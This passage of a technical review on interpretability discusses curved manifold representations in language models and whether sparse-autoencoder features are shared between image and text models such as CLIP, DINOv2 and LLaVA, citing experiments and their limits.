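The evidence against the simple linear picture is stronger for text, because researchers have traced particular quantities and tested them by intervention. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to add up their lengths in characters, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and estimate whether the next word fits.

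A linear probe on an early layer predicts the number of characters in the current line, explaining 98.5% of the variance. When the researchers averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. The probe's accuracy therefore does not show that the model stores the count along a single direction. Such a curve is a manifold, a shape that looks like a line or a flat sheet from close up.

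Ten dictionary features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two features are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. The ranges get wider as the count rises, much as people find it harder to tell 91 objects from 92 than one from two.

Intervention experiments are consistent with both descriptions of the count. Removing the six dimensions harmed the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within those dimensions with the average vector for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

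The curve is a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use up too much of the stream, while a straight line would make nearby counts hard to tell apart. Bending the line through a few dimensions keeps them distinct, but creates overlaps between distant counts. A small example uses points on a circle, each described by five coordinates, such that two points an angle Δ apart have the cosine

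(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

| Angle between the points | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises again for points on opposite sides. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, which they call ringing, in the vectors for character counts and in the directions of the ten features. In superposition terms, this is interference, but it follows the order of the counts, so it carries information about how the counts are related.

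Concepts other than character count also have curved shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found them for ages, temperatures, days of the week and colours in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. They describe activations as sums of points on a few curves or surfaces. The linear hypothesis is the special case in which every shape is a straight ray.

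An autoencoder can represent such a shape in two ways. A few features can span the whole subspace that contains it, so that the same features are active for every value, or many features can each cover a small stretch of it, like tiles. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders produce an untidy mixture of the two. This would help explain why dictionaries change between training runs, since the same curve can be tiled in many equally good ways. It may also help explain the weak correlation in DINOv2. Tiles on nearby stretches can have similar directions but be active on different inputs, so co-activation would be a poor guide to geometry even if the model arranged its concepts systematically.

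### Whether images and text depart in the same way

| | DINOv2 | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Position | about two dimensions in the last layers, with three concepts active throughout the dataset | character count on a curve in six dimensions |
| Near-opposite features | pairs such as black and white shirts | pairs among the most frequently active features |
| Proposed alternative | sums of points in convex regions | sums of points on curves or surfaces |
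| Interventions that test the shape | none reported | swapping character counts, moving between weekdays |

Some departures from the superposition picture look similar in vision transformers and language models. Both encode token position in a few dimensions that are constantly in use. Gurnee and colleagues note that such dimensions are poor candidates for superposition, because features can share dimensions with little interference only if they are rarely active together. Both kinds of model also represent related things in related directions, and a list of independent features omits these relationships.

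The proposed shapes differ, however. In a convex region, any point between two valid points is also valid, which usually isn't true on a curve. For example, the point halfway between the vectors for 20 and 120 characters lies off the curve and corresponds to no count in the model. Researchers could test which description suits vision transformers by varying a continuous visual quantity, such as the angle of a line or the hue of a surface, in small steps. They would average DINOv2's activations at each step, then check whether the averages trace a curve and whether points between them still produce sensible outputs.

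There is already a hint that images would behave like text. Gurnee and colleagues compare their ten features to the curve detectors of image networks, which cover all the possible angles just as the ten features cover the possible counts. Kim and colleagues found a family of curve detectors in a supervised ViT. The natural guess is that the activations behind these detectors form a closed loop, but nobody seems to have checked.

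The departures don't rule out superposition in either kind of model. Bhalla and colleagues point out that curves and surfaces can share space just as directions can, and must do so when their subspaces together need more dimensions than the layer has. But features can also outnumber dimensions without superposition. The ten character-count features occupy only six dimensions, yet they describe a single quantity that has those dimensions to itself. Some of DINOv2's 32,000 concepts may likewise be pieces of larger shapes, and until researchers can group them, the ratio of 42 concepts per dimension doesn't measure how many separate things the model represents.

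## Features shared between images and text

Image and text models could both store sparse features on overlapping directions without having any features in common. An image model might have features for whiskers and shadows, for example, while a text model has features for citations and verb endings. Researchers test for shared features by looking for ones that respond to the same thing whether it appears in a picture or is mentioned in text.

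### Text features that respond to pictures

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet only on text, but the model also accepts images. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on pictures of the bridge, and features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure also responded to matching pictures. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages. The dictionary's training did not reward matches between languages or between words and pictures, so these matches must come from the model.

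The researchers chose these four features as examples because they are easy to interpret. It is unknown how many of the 34 million features respond to matching pictures. Claude 3 Sonnet also had to answer questions about pictures. This requirement presumably favored representing pictures in the same way as words, and it doesn't apply to a network that learned only from images.

In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) looked for features that recognise drawings made of text. They used ASCII art, which builds pictures from typed characters, and SVG, an image format that describes shapes in code. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature was active on the eyes of an ASCII face, on the circles that draw eyes in SVG code, and on sentences about eyes in several languages. The researchers had removed all comments that named the parts of the drawing.

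The eye feature depends on context. An @ sign activates it only after a few lines that outline a head, and an SVG circle only after the circle for the face. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes to the top, the feature no longer activated. In a dog drawn by a person, they found no nose features until they moved the nose below the eyes in the code. The order matters because a language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it.

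Features found in prose can also control the shape of a drawing. The researchers used ordinary sentences to find their steering features. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley face, asked for a similar drawing, and pushed a "say smile" feature below zero. The model drew a frown, and at intermediate strengths it drew a straight mouth.

The results, which Tarng and colleagues call preliminary, show that one feature can cover very different kinds of text. They are limited to text because the model read every drawing as text tokens rather than pixels.

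### Connecting an image encoder to a frozen language model

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether features learned from text can describe real pictures. They connected CLIP's ViT-L/14 to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model, with a linear adapter, which is essentially one matrix that converts each of CLIP's 256 patch vectors to Gemma's input size. They trained only the adapter, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. Gemma's weights stayed fixed, so it couldn't develop new features for pictures, and existing sparse autoencoders for its layers still applied.

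The combined model worked about as well as the first version of LLaVA, whose language model had also learned from pictures. On a test of identifying which objects are present, it scored 72.6%, compared with 69.2% for the first LLaVA and 87% for the next version.

At each layer, Venhoff and colleagues ran the image tokens through Gemma's text dictionary and measured three things:

- the reconstruction error,
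- the share of the dictionary's features that were active,
- how often the description of at least one of the three most active features matched something in the picture, as judged by GPT-4o.

The last measure excluded features that were active on more than 5% of the images or 0.5% of the original text. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the dictionaries reconstructed image tokens poorly and used more features to do so, and the descriptions fitted the pictures less often. The question can't explain the match in later layers, because the image tokens come before it and can't attend to it. The matching test is as lenient as the one for VISTA, though. Scoring the same descriptions against randomly chosen pictures would show how many matches to expect by chance.

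Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the output of a vision transformer is fundamentally misaligned with the early layers of a language model. The two models may still share features. A language model's early layers combine pieces of words into meanings, whereas an image token has already passed through all of CLIP's layers when it arrives. The image token may therefore resemble a text token from much later in the language model.

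*LatentLens* (2026) found this pattern in other pairs of models by comparing image tokens with text tokens from every layer. With the language model OLMo-7B and the image encoder SigLIP, most of the nearest matches for image tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B, image tokens from any layer were closest to text tokens from layer 16. If Gemma behaves similarly, Venhoff and colleagues used the wrong dictionaries for the early image tokens. Running those tokens through the dictionary for layer 18 would test this.

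The mismatch is also avoidable. VISTA trains the connection to fit the text dictionaries, which made image tokens resemble text from the first layer on.

The adapter is linear, so it can rotate and stretch CLIP's feature directions but can't compute new features from them. Much of the information Gemma uses to recognise an object must therefore already be in CLIP's output in a simple form. However, the match appears only after Gemma's own layers process the tokens further, and CLIP's training on captions may also contribute to it. VISTA worked better with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, than with CLIP, so an image encoder doesn't have to learn from captions to be compatible with text features.

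### Shared features that the model may not use

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model whose language part did learn from images. They trained autoencoders on a mixture of image and text tokens at five layers. Human raters described what a feature's top images had in common, then did the same for its top texts. A feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features rose with depth, which agrees with the result for Gemma.

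The researchers then tried to make the model describe an image of one ImageNet class as if it showed another. They averaged the activations for images of each class and added the difference between the two averages to every image token. This worked well. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards pizza, the model described a picnic, so it kept the outdoor setting. They also made steering vectors from the class names, using either the matrix the model uses to choose its next word or its activations on those words, but these did no better than random vectors.

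The timing may explain the failure. The model's descriptions stayed coherent when the researchers set all image tokens to zero starting at a layer after layer 12, so the model had already moved most of the information to the text tokens. The image tokens become more like text mainly in later layers, when the model has nearly stopped using them. A match between image tokens and text features in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model uses those features to interpret the image. Setting the image tokens to zero at layer 18 in Gemma would show whether this is also true of that model.

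### Dictionaries that split by modality

CLIP should be an easy place to find shared features, because its training gives matching images and captions similar vectors. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on the final vectors of CLIP and three similar models, using both images and texts. They gave each feature a modality score:

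modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on texts)

A feature that responds only to images scores 1, one that responds only to text scores 0, and one that responds equally to both scores 0.5. Most features scored close to 0 or 1, and the split was even clearer among the most heavily used features.

The 512 most used features, which account for 99% of the total activation, are consistent across training runs. When the researchers retrained the dictionary with different random seeds, these features had an average similarity of 0.92 to their best matches, compared with 0.16 for the whole dictionary.

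Still, when the researchers used each feature's direction as a classifier, many of the directions could tell image vectors from text vectors only slightly better than chance. The researchers explain this by the autoencoder's sparsity step, which keeps only the top scores. Suppose a feature needs a score of 0.28 to be kept, and its direction has a dot product of about 0.25 with photographs of dogs and about 0.30 with captions about dogs. The feature will be active on the captions and never on the photographs, so the autoencoder has to use a different feature for the photographs, even though the first feature's direction would describe them almost as well.

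Papadimitriou and colleagues use a bridge score to find such pairs. For an image feature i and a text feature j, it is

Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢzⱼ over matching images and captions) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

where z is a feature's activation and d its direction. If the average product is 0.5 and the directions have a cosine of 0.6, the score is 0.3. Two features that are active together just as strongly but have nearly perpendicular directions score close to zero. High scores often connected whole groups of related features, not just single pairs. On this account, CLIP represents much of the meaning of images and captions in a common way, and the dictionary divides it into two sets of features with bridges between them.

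### Is the split in the model or in the autoencoder?

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the autoencoder is at least partly responsible for the split. They prove that if a completely split dictionary can rebuild a set of matching image and text vectors using K features per vector, another dictionary can do so using K + 1, with each matching pair sharing some features. But the second dictionary needs an extra entry for every pair in the data, so three million captioned photographs would add three million entries, which could just memorise the pairs. The theorem shows that a split is not mathematically necessary, but it does not show that a dictionary of reasonable size with shared concepts exists.

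Their method is better evidence. It adds a group-sparse penalty to the training of a TopK autoencoder:

Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

where zᵢ and wᵢ are the activations of feature i on an image and on its caption. If each activates one feature with a strength of 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41, when it is the same feature and 2 when it isn't. Training therefore favours shared features. The method also hides a random part of the dictionary during training, the same part for an image and its caption, so that both have to choose from the same remaining features.

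To test the result, Kaushik and colleagues classified images by comparing their active features with those of the class names, which only works if the two share features. On ImageNet, the new dictionary was right 37% of the time, an ordinary TopK dictionary 30%, and CLIP's original vectors 69%. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the figures were 84%, 66% and 92%, in the same order. The penalty helps, but on ImageNet it doesn't recover most of the lost accuracy.

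Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, assume that a concept shared by images and text has the same average squared activation on both. They trained an autoencoder with a small added reward for similar activations on matching image-text pairs. In artificial data where shared features had the same direction in both modalities, an ordinary autoencoder recovered the pattern of feature use with an accuracy of 0.29, and theirs with 0.52. Where the directions differed, both scored about 0.82. An autoencoder can thus split a feature that is the same in images and text, and the reward doesn't seem to create shared features where there are none.

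In CLIP and five similar models, most features were active on both images and text. A few very strong features were active on only one, and these acted much like labels for "image" or "text". They account for the well-known modality gap, in which image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions even when the image and text match. After the researchers removed the single-modality features, the two regions largely merged. The removal changed retrieval scores, which measure how well the vectors match images to captions, by about 0.02 or less in five of the six models. The change was 0.125 in CLIP ViT-B/32, so the single-modality features, or the process of removing them, mattered more in that model than the paper's summary suggests.

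Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, attribute more of the split between image and text features to the model itself. They trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors, then matched features that tended to be active on the same image-caption pairs. In four models, matched features usually had different directions. In CLIP, the activations of the image and text features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

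If this is right, an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs better by splitting the concept. Merging two directions with a cosine of ρ into one halfway between them leaves (1 − ρ)/2 of each feature's squared strength unexplained, which is 21% for baseball. Lee and colleagues prove that when features are very sparse, an autoencoder with enough features does best by keeping the two directions separate. A strong enough reward for alignment makes it merge them, but reconstruction gets worse.

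They propose to keep the two dictionaries separate and renumber the text features so that each has the same number as its image partner. They compared this with the other methods on CLIP ViT-B/32, using the same total number of parameters. The table shows how often an image's best match, judged only by active features, was one of its own captions, and how often the features identified the right ImageNet class.

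| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Right caption | Right ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| With the reward of Dhimoïla and colleagues | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| With the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two, with features matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The reconstruction errors are for the caption test. Separate dictionaries do best on captions and about as well as the group-sparse penalty on classes, and their error is lower than the penalty's. The method of Dhimoïla and colleagues may have done poorly partly because Lee and colleagues used a TopK autoencoder, while Dhimoïla and colleagues had used one that picks features one after another.

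The distance between matched directions is harder to interpret, because autoencoders often learn different directions even when only the random seed changes. A fair baseline would apply the same matching to two image dictionaries trained with different seeds. If the matched directions there also had cosines of about 0.6, we could infer little about CLIP from the gap between image and text features.

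The two papers also make different assumptions. Lee and colleagues assume that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths, so any gap between their vectors must come from those concepts having different directions for images and text. Dhimoïla and colleagues allow concepts that occur in only one modality, such as bad cropping in a photograph, and these can produce a gap even if all shared concepts have identical directions. The second assumption seems more realistic because captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, but both effects could occur together.

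The split between image and text features probably comes from both CLIP and the autoencoder. CLIP seems to place images and text in somewhat different positions, and perhaps gives some concepts slightly different directions in each. The autoencoder then turns these small differences into all-or-nothing ones, because a feature that just misses the cut-off counts as absent. Counts of single-modality features therefore exaggerate how differently CLIP represents images and text.

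### Training for shared features

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, made CLIP itself sparse instead of adding an autoencoder afterwards. They put a ReLU at the end of both encoders and made the output vectors 72 times as long, with 55,296 entries. On average, fewer than 1% of the entries were active, and most of the active ones responded to both images and words. A "British" feature, for instance, responded to pictures of currency, buildings and food and to the names of British cities.

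The model classified 77.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data. It did slightly better than the ordinary model on average over six such tests, but was worse at matching images to captions.

Shared features are almost unavoidable in this design. CLIP compares an image with a caption by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If no entry can be negative, an entry contributes only when it is active in both vectors. If images and text used entirely separate entries, every pair would have a similarity of zero and the model could not learn. Ordinary CLIP models don't have this restriction, so Qin and colleagues caution that their findings don't directly transfer to them. They do show that a set of mostly shared features is enough to do CLIP's job.

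Most features were already shared between images and text after 1% of training, so they don't seem to begin as separate image and text features that merge later. Their meanings continued to change, however. One feature first responded to red fruit and various creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to the dog rose, the plant that bears them. Another responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, and then to David Beckham.

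In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) tried to improve shared features in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images, by making them more specific in images. In an ordinary dictionary, a feature for a park bench might also be active on the grass around it. To discourage this, they grouped neighbouring patches that attend to each other into regions, then penalised features that were active in several regions and regions that used many features.

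At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the best-fitting region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. This result is partly circular, since training formed regions in the same way. More relevant here, the share of features with matching descriptions for images and text rose by 4.3% at layer 5, although the penalties applied only to images. But the researchers chose the example images partly by how well the active patches fitted a single region, which left some of a feature's stray activations out of the examples given to the model that writes the descriptions.

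In the ordinary dictionary at layer 15, the monosemanticity score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that clean visual features are harder to learn. They may be right, but the scores depend so much on the similarity measure that comparing the image and text scores means little.

### Models that never shared any training

All the models discussed so far had some training that connected images with text. Separately trained networks also seem able to develop the same types of features. Curve detectors appear in both CNNs and vision transformers, and position detectors appear in both vision transformers and language models.

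In 2025, Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal sparse autoencoders to look systematically for features shared across vision models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all use the same list of features. The autoencoder takes one model's activations for an image and is trained to reconstruct every model's activations for that image. The shared features they found ranged from colours and textures to object parts and whole objects.

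This design lets a concept have a different direction in each model, so it avoids the problem that Lee and colleagues raise for a single dictionary. But it rewards features that help reconstruct the activations of several models at once, so it is better at finding common features than at measuring what share of each model's features are common. The models studied also all process images. With an image model and a language model, the inputs would have to be pictures and their captions, and anything the captions leave out could not become a shared feature.

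Different language models seem to share even the overlaps between unrelated features. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic features carry over between models with different designs and training. This is more likely if superposition groups the features than if they overlap by chance. Testing whether the same unrelated concepts also interfere in an image model would show whether the pattern extends beyond text.

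### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they get larger and learn from more data, whether images, text or something else. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that photographs and sentences are different projections of the same reality, and that a good enough model of either will recover much the same structure.

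Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement compares an image model with a language model on a set of captioned images. For each image, it finds the k images whose vectors are closest in the image model. For that image's caption, it finds the k captions whose vectors are closest in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common, averaged over all image-caption pairs. If k is 3, and a photograph's neighbours are items 4, 7 and 9 while its caption's are 4, 9 and 12, the agreement for that pair is ⅔.

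Huh and colleagues took 1,024 image-text pairs and measured how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours were the same in a vision model and a language model. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest scores were only about 16%. Random lists would share about 1%, so the models have something in common. Most of their neighbours still differed, and the researchers left open whether that was noise or a real disagreement.

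*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis, finding that vision and language models agree on fine distinctions of meaning that also match human judgements. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) is more critical. It found that agreement dropped when the number of pairs increased from 1,024 to millions and the number of neighbours stayed small, but remained stable when the number of neighbours could grow to 1% of the set.

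Some drop in agreement is inevitable, because random agreement falls from 1% to 0.001% when one looks for 10 neighbours among a million items instead of a thousand. The closest matches to a photograph of a spaniel on a beach may be any other dogs in a set of a thousand, but in a set of millions they may all be spaniels on beaches, and the models then have to agree on details such as the light or the pose. The original result used ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1%, so it concerned broad similarity, and at that level it still holds. The models seem to agree on what kind of thing a picture shows and much less on the details. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that neither stronger language models nor richer captions close this gap, and that the trend towards more agreement weakens for newer language models.

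We can't determine whether two models share features from how well they agree about neighbours. Suppose an image model and a language model both have features for dogs and for grass, but the grass feature is stronger in the image model and the dog feature is stronger in the language model. A dog on a lawn will then have other lawns as its neighbours in the image model and other dogs in the language model, so the agreement score would be low even though the models share every feature.

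*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) comes closer to comparing features. It uses the Jacobian lens, which gives each word the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Each class in an image classifier gets a direction in the same way. The paper reports that a single rotation, fitted on only some of the words, approximately aligns these directions between vision and language models.

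If the match is close, two concepts that overlap in a language model will overlap about as much in a vision model, because a rotation preserves angles. This would extend Gong and colleagues' finding to images, if it holds for unrelated concepts as well as for those close in meaning, like "dog" and "wolf".

The paper also tested the match by steering. It took a word's direction from a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to some of the image tokens in a vision-language model. The model's output then changed to a different object, but only for the part of the picture where the direction had been added. Rajaram and colleagues had failed to steer image tokens with directions from text, possibly because they did not rotate the directions, though the models and methods also differ. The steered model contains a language model, so this experiment does not test a network trained only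 on images.

The Jacobian lens also finds directions only for words and classes, so it can't show whether a language model has any counterpart to a vision transformer's features for cast shadows, lens distortion or the upper halves of curves.
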